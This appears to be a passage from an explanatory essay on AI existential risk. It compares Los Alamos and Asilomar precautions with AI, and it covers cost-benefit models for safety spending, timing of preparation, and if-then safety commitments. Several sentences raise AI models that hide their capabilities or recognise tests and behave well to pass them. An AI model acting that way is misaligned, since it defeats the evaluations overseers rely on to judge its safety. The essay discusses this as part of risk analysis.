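The written reasons can provide information that a probability alone does not. Harford tells of planners at a big mainframe maker who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. An exact p(doom) would be similarly incomplete if it did not distinguish a sudden takeover from gradual disempowerment, since the two call for different precautions.

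A person can also give a low estimate and still think AI risk deserves attention. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, superforecasters gave AI the largest share, although they thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. They may have thought AI risk was underfunded. After the tournament, the organisers asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, and the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second.

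## Los Alamos and Asilomar, two precautions taken before any harm

Scientists have sometimes acted against a disaster that nobody had ever observed, without an agreed estimate of its probability. In 1942 physicists working towards the first atomic bomb asked whether it could set fire to the atmosphere. In 1974 biologists halted some of their own experiments because the results might spread disease. Both fears proved unfounded. But the physicists could mostly answer their question by calculation, and the biologists could answer theirs with experiments on bacteria and mice. AI developers probably cannot yet settle their own question in either way.

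### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley with J. Robert Oppenheimer and other physicists, Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make light nuclei fuse and release far more energy. Nitrogen nuclei can fuse too, and air is mostly nitrogen. If the bomb started that reaction, and the reaction heated the surrounding air enough to keep going, it might spread around the world.

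Oppenheimer took a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. The two men discussed the problem at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and decided that only further experiments could rule out ignition, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, worked through the physics and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview reproduced in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023).

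Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946. They reasoned that the reaction could spread only if newly heated air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy. The hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and these escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists compared the two rates in a "safety factor":

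safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy produced per second

If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that they would fuse practically every time they touched. Even on that assumption, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reprints, says the factor fell as low as 1.6, but only at tens of billions of degrees. That is more than a thousand times hotter than the centre of the Sun, and far hotter than any bomb then under consideration could produce.

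Because the physicists had exaggerated the danger, the true safety factor was higher than 1.6. If only one pair of touching nuclei in ten fused, the air would produce a tenth as much energy and the factor would be 16. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction in the 1950s, and Wiescher and Langanke report that it was less likely than LA-602 had assumed.

LA-602 still could not exclude some more complicated way for the reaction to spread, and it ended by calling for further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. A team led by Gregory Breit redid the analysis in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s physicists at the Livermore laboratory in California calculated that a runaway reaction in the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb several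 hundred thousand times more powerful than any ever exploded.

### Compton's three in a million

The first atomic test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, a year before LA-602. It is less clear how sure the physicists were that day that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Bethe said the possibility never occurred to him at the test, because his only worry was that a part he had helped design would fail. Wellerstein thinks Bethe later played down how much concern had remained. In October 1945 Teller wrote that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

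The best-known number comes from Compton, whom the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed for a magazine in 1959. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account. Compton told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

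Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis for such a figure in LA-602. He asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary, and Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had written in the 1970s that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected Buck. If he did, the figure is good evidence of how much danger one of the project's leaders would accept, though poor evidence of how great the danger was. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, and almost none of them knew that anyone was considering the question. A three-in-a-million risk to all of them corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths.

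### When the safety argument is wrong

Physicists at Los Alamos got a different fusion calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), but it yielded 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had overlooked a reaction in the heavier one, lithium-7, that contributed most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The explosion overwhelmed the instruments meant to record it, according to *experiment in annihilation*, a chronicle that draws on press reports of the time.

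*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites Castle Bravo as a mistake by capable scientists who knew the stakes were high. The bomb's designers understood the theory, but their model was too narrow. A 2.5-fold error like theirs would have exceeded the smallest safety factor in LA-602. The ignition argument was better protected, however, because it used assumptions chosen to overstate the danger, whereas the bomb's designers tried to predict the yield as accurately as they could.

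Ord and colleagues draw a general conclusion about safety arguments. An argument gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose that an argument puts the risk at one in a billion. It looks solid, so there is only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the disaster is still unlikely, with a probability of one in a thousand. Then:

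(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The risk is about a thousand times higher than the argument's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake in the reasoning. The table shows how the total risk changes if the chance of disaster is one in a thousand whenever the reasoning fails.

| Safety case | Chance that the reasoning fails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
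| One argument, which gives one in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| One argument, which gives zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| The first argument after more careful checking | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| Two independent arguments, either of which is enough | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

Reducing the argument's own estimate from one in a billion to zero makes almost no difference. A second argument helps a great deal, but only if it is independent of the first, because two teams that rely on the same wrong measurement will both be wrong.

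A one in a thousand chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1% to 2% of doses wrong.

A closer example is a particle collider near New York that opened in 2000. Some people had feared that its collisions could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Moon or visible stars. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years on the strength of this argument, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in it. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because we could not have observed its destruction,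 just as no society can record its own extinction. They corrected for this and still found the risk to be less than one in a trillion per year.

Kent criticises the same safety case for a different reason. One group of physicists had calculated upper limits on the risk under several assumptions. One limit was as high as about one in 10,000, and the group wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk at that limit would mean 600,000 expected deaths. The physicists, who also had theoretical arguments they found convincing, withdrew the phrase after Kent objected. He concluded that society should agree on acceptable limits on risk before an experiment and involve experts who have no stake in it.

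Some readers object that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary estimates, but point out that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. They also consider the worry that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They reply that, without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end it.

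Their arithmetic matters most for people who are extremely confident that AI is safe. Thorstad put the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about one in five million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is seriously wrong, and that Carlsmith's original 5% is right if it is. The total risk is then about 0.05%, or 2,500 times Thorstad's figure. Thorstad may already have allowed for his own mistakes, in which case his figure doesn't need this correction, but an estimate that low requires extraordinary confidence that he has not missed anything.

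The same reasoning lowers estimates near certainty. If an argument for a 99% chance of catastrophe has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 5% if it is wrong, the total risk is just under 90%. The reasoning is of little use for an estimate of 5% or 10%, because a mistake there could change the answer in either direction.

### The biologists' moratorium

Biologists in the early 1970s had no equation like the one in LA-602. They had learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources, often different species. Paul Berg's group at Stanford University joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

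Scientists at a 1973 conference on nucleic acids decided to take such concerns to the public, as *A Controversy On Tape* describes. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment, leaving the rest of molecular biology free to continue. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind would give bacteria combinations of genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell.

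The moratorium was voluntary and was to last until an international conference could assess the risks. That conference took place at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). About 140 people attended, mostly scientists, with some lawyers and journalists.

The Asilomar participants replaced the halt with graded rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles behind them: researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment, and its strength should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier work required sealed cabinets, controlled airflow or restricted access, and sometimes weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The participants recommended postponing the most dangerous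 experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

The participants knew that their risk estimates were rough. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that they expected matching containment to risk to be intuitive at first and to improve with knowledge. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the recommendations into rules for the researchers it paid. Scientists then ran experiments to test these fears. One group put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found them far less infectious than the virus. Other work indicated that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut and was very unlikely to become dangerous. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

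The feared epidemics never happened, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. Whether he was right depends on what biologists could have known in 1974, before anyone had done the tests that later reassured them. The moratorium delayed a limited set of experiments by about eight months, which seems a small sacrifice. The stricter rules that followed lasted longer and are harder to defend in every detail.

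### Acting before the effects are known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the general difficulty, now called Collingridge's dilemma. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but nobody knows yet what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. By the time the damage to children's brains was well documented, refineries and car engines depended on the lead, and removing it took decades.

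The "evidence dilemma" of Bengio and colleagues is a version of this problem for AI policy. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can monitor and easily correct, rather than always acting early, because early action might steer a technology in the wrong direction. Asilomar fits this advice well because the biologists acted early but expected to revise their rules.

The precautionary principle is the best-known case for acting early. Governments adopted a moderate version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe before it goes ahead.

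The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent, because precautions create risks of their own. A regulator that keeps a new drug off the market until its safety is beyond doubt protects patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. If the principle applies to every risk, it forbids both approving the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they concentrate on the danger that frightens them.

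Francis Black of Yale made much the same complaint at an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes his warning that safety measures would reduce the number of research grants and delay the control of cancer. He concluded that scientists should accept some risk. A permanent ban on recombinant DNA would have led to deaths. By 1978 researchers had used bacteria to make human insulin, which many people with diabetes now depend on.

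Sunstein's objection refutes the idea that caution is automatically the safe choice, but it doesn't rule out every precaution. He favors special attention to catastrophic risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate, provided that regulators also count the harm their measures would do. For AI, regulators would have to count the patients who might have benefited from faster medical research, and the possibility that careful companies would slow down and leave the lead to careless ones. They would also have to ask how likely the catastrophe is, and people cannot agree on the estimates.

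### Do the precedents carry over to AI?

Both scares proved false, but two famous cases are too small a sample to suggest that the fear of AI will prove false too, and at Castle Bravo the scientists were not worried enough. People dismissed the two fears because they had specific evidence against each, not merely because the fears sounded far-fetched. The case for dismissing the fear of AI in the same way depends on whether similar evidence exists.

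LA-602 used known physics to estimate the most energy that burning nitrogen could produce and compared it with the energy the air would lose. Researchers have no such upper limit for what a highly capable AI system might do, and no theory that predicts its goals from its training. In this respect AI is closer to recombinant DNA, which biologists had to learn about by experiment. But they could expose mice to bacteria carrying the DNA, and the bacteria could not recognise the test and behave differently.

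Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the bomb test with the release of AI models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and it called for more research. Häggström finds this eerily similar to the end of LA-602, which he treats as if it came before the Trinity test, although it came after. The two are similar, but LA-602 gave a general reason to expect that the reaction would die out, whereas OpenAI had run some tests and not seen the ability. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover everything a model will meet in use, and that a deceptive model could hide what it can do.

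*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and the paper argues that decision-makers must work with rough expert judgements. This fairly answers anyone who wants reliable probabilities before acting. But the engineers did have better evidence, because they had inspected damaged seals from earlier flights. The paper also rejects the charge that AI warnings exploit tiny probabilities of enormous harm, since the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is more than a thousand times Compton's limit.

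Far fewer people had to agree in the earlier cases. One government controlled the American bomb, and a small group of physicists could have advised it to stop. The biologists had to persuade laboratories in several countries, but relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most of those depended on public grants. European countries did not need identical rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that an advisory committee of European biologists compared the American and British guidelines in 1976 and let each country choose between them.

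Frontier AI involves rival companies and governments, so a closer comparison might be the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that came into force a month after Asilomar. It had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years despite having joined. A voluntary halt can work among scientists who know one another and can read one another's papers, but it is much weaker among governments that hide what they are doing.

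No one had asked the public in 1945 either, and Häggström doubts that AI companies have done much better. He rejects requiring every person's consent, because one refusal could then stop any large project, but he thinks such a risk needs democratic approval. He also warns against setting an acceptable risk for each product separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continuing to develop AI. If companies took a new 2% risk with every model, humanity would have about a 49% chance of surviving 35 releases (0.98³⁵).

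Restraint was also easier for the biologists because little money was at stake. In 1974 there was hardly a biotechnology industry to oppose them, and Genentech, which later helped make the bacterial insulin, was founded only in 1976. The scientists who accepted the moratorium risked losing some time and perhaps a discovery. An AI company that stops may lose customers and investors to a rival within months, and its employees may own shares whose value depends on its growth. The leaders of the bomb project were under a different pressure, because they feared that Germany would build the weapon first. Compton told Buck that even Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of mankind, but he was recalling this years later, and the result of his calculation meant that he never had to choose.

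The moratorium was easy to lift, whereas nobody could have recalled a new germ once it had spread. A similar imbalance favors caution with AI, since a company can resume training after a delay but cannot take back a model that outsiders have downloaded. A delay in AI might still have lasting effects, for example if a less careful rival used it to catch up. The biologists also knew roughly what they needed to find out before relaxing their rules, such as whether the bacteria could survive in the gut and infect animals. AI developers and their critics have not agreed on what they would need to learn before ending a halt, so it could end too early under commercial pressure or continue long after it stopped being useful.

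## What early action is worth when the date is unknown

The biologists of 1974 gave up about eight months of work on a few kinds of experiment. Making AI safer, or delaying it, could require giving up far more, so it helps to know what a given reduction in risk is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) puts a price on it with the method that American agencies already use for safety rules. This price is easy to derive, but it is much harder to say what the money would achieve or when to spend it.

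### The price of a 1% risk

American agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million. Nobody is offering that sum to escape certain death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Applying the same rate to a larger risk gives:

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

The United States produces about $85,000 per person each year, so removing a 1% risk of death would be worth more than a year of the country's output. A sum that large is plausible because it would protect all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40. Jones suggests that if the danger were ten to twenty years away, people could spread the cost by paying 5% to 10% of their income each year. The calculation counts only people who are already alive, but it assumes they would pay at the same rate to remove a 1% risk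 as a tiny one, although few could pay more than a year's income.

Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans cut back economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, losing nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP). A similar sacrifice to avoid a larger risk from AI therefore does not look outlandish. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. People could also see the virus killing others, so their response is weak evidence of what they would give up before anyone had died.

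### What would the money buy?

A person might pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk but should pay much less for a measure that removes only a little of it. Jones, in his main example, assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best level of spending in his model is 15.8% of GDP every year. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best level is 8.3%.

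Jones then ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk from a range of 0% to 2% and varying how well spending reduces it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about 33%, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

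The highest spending figures are hard to reconcile with the value of life the model assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The formula appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. The simulations use the same formula, so their results are probably too high as well.

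A simpler test avoids this problem. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points:

$8,500 ÷ $10,000,000 = 0.085%

In the forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median risk of extinction by 2050 was 1.1%. At that level, the spending has to remove about a thirteenth of the risk to justify its cost. The superforecasters' median was 0.03%, so even removing the whole risk would not justify the cost unless the spending also prevented smaller disasters. Jones also tries a version that counts one future generation as large as the present one, which triples the stakes. The spending would then need to remove only about 0.03 percentage points of risk.

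Nobody has measured how $310 billion a year of safety work would affect the risk. Jones assumes figures for this effect, and his case for spending at least 1% of GDP depends on them. The test above is too strict in one respect, because it counts only American lives, while a lower risk of extinction would benefit everyone.

AI companies are unlikely to spend such sums voluntarily. Jones describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which each company reasons that the race will continue no matter what it does and that it may be safer than its rivals. He raises the possibility of taxing the specialised chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

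### How much risk could growth justify?

Jones's spending model assumes that AI development goes ahead. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks whether it should. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but also carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. For Americans that value is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. The yearly loss is then 1% × 6 = 6%, less than the 10% gain. But as people get richer, they have more to lose by dying. When the value of a year reaches 10, the loss equals the gain and they should stop.

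How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that it reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If doubling consumption instead cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start in either case, because the expected loss in the first year is 2% × 6 = 12%, more than the 10% gain from growth.

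In the second case, even infinite wealth would not justify a large risk of death. On a scale where death is 0 and a year of present American life is 6, a year of infinite consumption is only 7. A person would therefore accept at most a one in seven (about 14%) chance of death to get it. Jones puts the limit at about 7%, because ordinary growth would make people richer even without AI. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extends Jones's first model to include growth without AI, and also finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

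The acceptable extinction risk rises sharply if AI also improves medicine. Assuming 10% growth and the faster fall in the value of consumption, Jones finds that a one-time risk of up to 4.9% is acceptable. If AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose value in this model as extra dollars do. Longer lives are therefore a better argument for developing AI quickly than greater wealth.

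### An invented example with three dates

Timing raises a separate problem, which an example with invented numbers can show. In the example, dangerous AI will arrive in 2, 8 or 25 years, and each date is equally likely. Without preparation, it carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Preparation takes five years and cuts the risk to 4%, but does nothing until it is complete. A government can start now or wait for a warning sign.

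| AI arrives in | Start now | Wait for a sign 3 years ahead | Wait for a sign 6 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 years | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| 25 years | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | 6% | 10% | 6% |

Starting now is too late if AI arrives in two years but early enough for the other dates, so the average risk is 6%. If the government instead waits for a sign that comes three years ahead, it never has enough time, and the risk stays at 10%. If the sign comes six years ahead, waiting gives the same protection as starting now, and the government doesn't pay for it until it needs to.

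The case for acting early therefore rests on warning time being shorter than preparation time. A late arrival date does not help a government that waits too long. If AI arrives in year 25 and the warning comes in year 22, the government is as unprepared as it would have been in year 8.

Looking for the sign can strengthen the case for starting now. If a reliable three-year sign has not appeared yet, the government can rule out arrival in two years. Starting now would then leave a 4% risk, while waiting would still leave 10%. But people can miss signs or argue about them, as they did over the break-ins of 2026. If officials recognise the six-year sign only four times in five, waiting for it leaves an average risk of 6.8%.

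A five-year programme won't help if AI arrives in two years. For that case, a government needs measures that work right away, such as tighter security around existing models or a rehearsed plan for shutting one down. If these measures reduced the risk in the two-year case from 10% to 8%, the average risk with an immediate start would fall from 6% to 5.3%.

Preparations often depend on institutions that move slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that some solutions are available only before AI greatly speeds up research. Their examples include agreements to share power and reforms that let institutions act faster. They point out that American regulators held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the makers announced the trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' notice of such meetings.

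AI could also shorten the warning time. If technical progress became ten times as fast, a sign that would have given six years' warning would give about seven months', but a treaty might take as long to negotiate as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century running at that speed, with the Cuban missile crisis over in 31 hours. A government that relies on today's warning times might get less warning than it expects.

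### Why irreversible choices can favor waiting

Waiting can be valuable when people expect to learn something useful. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this for development that permanently destroys a natural area. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a dam would produce electricity worth 100 but flood a valley that will turn out to be worth either 40 or 140, with equal probability. The valley's average value is 90, so building the dam now looks better than preserving the valley.

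Suppose waiting a year would reveal the valley's value and cost 5 in lost electricity. The planner could then keep the valley if it was worth 140, or build the dam for a net 95 if the valley was worth 40. The average result is 117.5, compared with 100 for building at once. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

Releasing a dangerous AI system could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse. This favors delaying release if people would use the time to learn whether the system is safe. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to adopt a powerful technology more slowly if its harms are irreversible.

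But a precaution can be irreversible too. A government might spend billions on an inspection system and then find that dangerous AI uses different hardware. It could not recover the money, and the agency running the system might resist closure. If another year of research would show what to inspect, option value is a reason to delay the precaution. Waiting also causes a permanent loss, however, because the government cannot recover years it needed for preparation. The decision depends on which loss would be worse and whether the new information would arrive in time to be used. In the invented example, the three-year sign comes too late to be useful.

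Testing can help a developer decide when to launch an AI system. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models a developer who does not know how dangerous a finished system is. The developer keeps making it safer and runs periodic tests, which a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best plan has no fixed launch date, and the developer launches earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom stresses that this works only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. It also requires tests that a dangerous system cannot recognise and pass by behaving well.

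### Choosing without an agreed date

The averages in the timing example are based on a one in three chance for each date, but forecasters disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. Robust decision-making is a way to plan without first settling on probabilities. Planners compare measures across many futures and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them, even if it isn't the best in any.

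Suppose the government in the example can afford only one of three programmes. The last column shows each programme's largest shortfall against the best programme for the same date.

| Programme | 2 years | 8 years | 25 years | Furthest behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick measures that work at once | 8% | 8% | 8% | 7 points |
| Five-year preparation | 10% | 4% | 4% | 3 points |
| Twenty-year research programme | 10% | 10% | 1% | 6 points |

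The five-year programme is never more than three points behind, which makes it the most robust and gives people who disagree about the date a reason to choose it. Someone who thought arrival in 25 years more than twice as likely as arrival in 8 would still expect the twenty-year programme to do better. The ranking also depends on which programmes and dates the planners include, so they can still be unprepared for a future they left out. The five-year programme does nothing in the two-year case, which is a reason to pair it with some of the quick measures if the budget allows.

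Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of planning for AI in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They compare it to military planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They want governments to be able to change course and to decide in advance what evidence would make them do so. For example, a government could review its plans once AI systems complete software projects that take several weeks, or once they do more than half of AI research.

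Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments wait to adjust employment policy until they see effects on jobs, but base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do. That makes sense because a government can still help workers after they lose their jobs, but it can't help anyone after an extinction. A trigger for reviewing policy is useful only if enough time remains to respond once it is reached. Sarma and colleagues accept that much of this preparation might come too late if AI matches people at most work within one to four years, and they take this as a reason for urgency.

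### The lives that delay could cost

Delaying advanced AI could also mean more deaths if it would cure diseases. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die without an operation that might kill them immediately. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and leaves future generations for later work.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live for about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

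(1 − risk of death) × 1,400 > 40

which allows any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of work lowers it by five percentage points. Over that year, people face a 2.5% chance of dying from other causes, and half of those who die would have survived an immediate launch, so these deaths offset about 1.25 points of that gain. Waiting remains worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 19%, which takes 9.4 years. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months.

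The figure of 2.5% overstates the loss of life from waiting. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. With that rate, waiting is worthwhile under Bostrom's formula until the risk has fallen to about 6%. The death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, so the right figure for a long delay is between 0.8% and 2.5%. Even so, a planner who accepted all of Bostrom's other assumptions would usually wait longer than he calculates.

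The model also treats very different outcomes as equal. By its measure, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would be an improvement, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. Most people would consider that monstrous. Häggström, the critic of AI companies' risk-taking, writes in *full speed ahead* that he finds the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

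Delay would still do harm, though much less if narrower AI tools could find most of the same cures without the danger, and more if only superintelligence could. Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best course is to develop the system quickly but then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers can learn most about safety from the finished system. That plan assumes they could study the system without losing control of it.

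Other dangers also continue during a delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs them against the benefit of delay, using a guess that each extra year of alignment research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point. Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes hardly affect the comparison, since their yearly risk of causing extinction is about 0.0001%. By that guess, delay would increase the total risk only if other new technologies, such as engineered viruses, added more than about one percentage point a year.

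### When a tiny probability takes over

Counting the lives of future generations can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. If a trillion people might live in the future, a one in a million reduction in extinction risk saves a million lives on average. Nobody could detect a reduction that small, so anyone could claim it for a favored project. An opponent could reply that the project raises the risk by two in a million, and nobody could check that either.

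In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley say the longtermist argument, which rests on the value of the far future, implies that people should reduce existential risk even at extreme cost to those alive today. For that reason, they say, democratic governments cannot use it to guide policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

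Ordinary cost-benefit analysis limits the problem because it does not multiply a tiny probability by an unlimited number of lives. In Jones's main example, no spending would be justified if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. But a particular measure may barely reduce the danger even when the danger is large. A person who believes in a 10% risk still has to show that a proposed law would reduce it noticeably.

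### Rules made too early

An early rule may achieve nothing because the people writing it do not yet know what to regulate. For example, a government might limit the computing power companies may use to train a model. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year, and that improvements after the initial training provide another threefold gain. If both rates continued, a company could reach the same performance with a ninth of the computing power after one year and about an eightieth after two, so a limit that would prevent a dangerous system today might not prevent one by then.

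Bostrom lists ways that acting too early could make matters worse. People might conclude that a pause was pointless and refuse another when they needed one. Companies might spend their effort on paperwork instead of reducing risk, or AI work might move to less careful developers. These objections are strongest against rules that are hard to change and name a particular technology or date.

Governments can take some early measures before they know exactly what to prohibit. They can train inspectors, improve computer security and pay independent researchers to keep developing new tests, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. Some of this work would turn out to be useless, but governments could stop paying for it and would have closed off few other choices.

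## Commitments to stop at a danger threshold, and how they fared in 2026

AI companies have promised to act once a test detects a dangerous system, so that they don't have to guess when one will arrive. In these if-then commitments, a company names a dangerous capability in advance, along with the precaution it will take when a model has it. This approach is safe only if the test detects the capability early enough for the precaution to be ready. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had reached thresholds they had set. Both companies also delayed some of their work and rewrote their commitments.

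### The design

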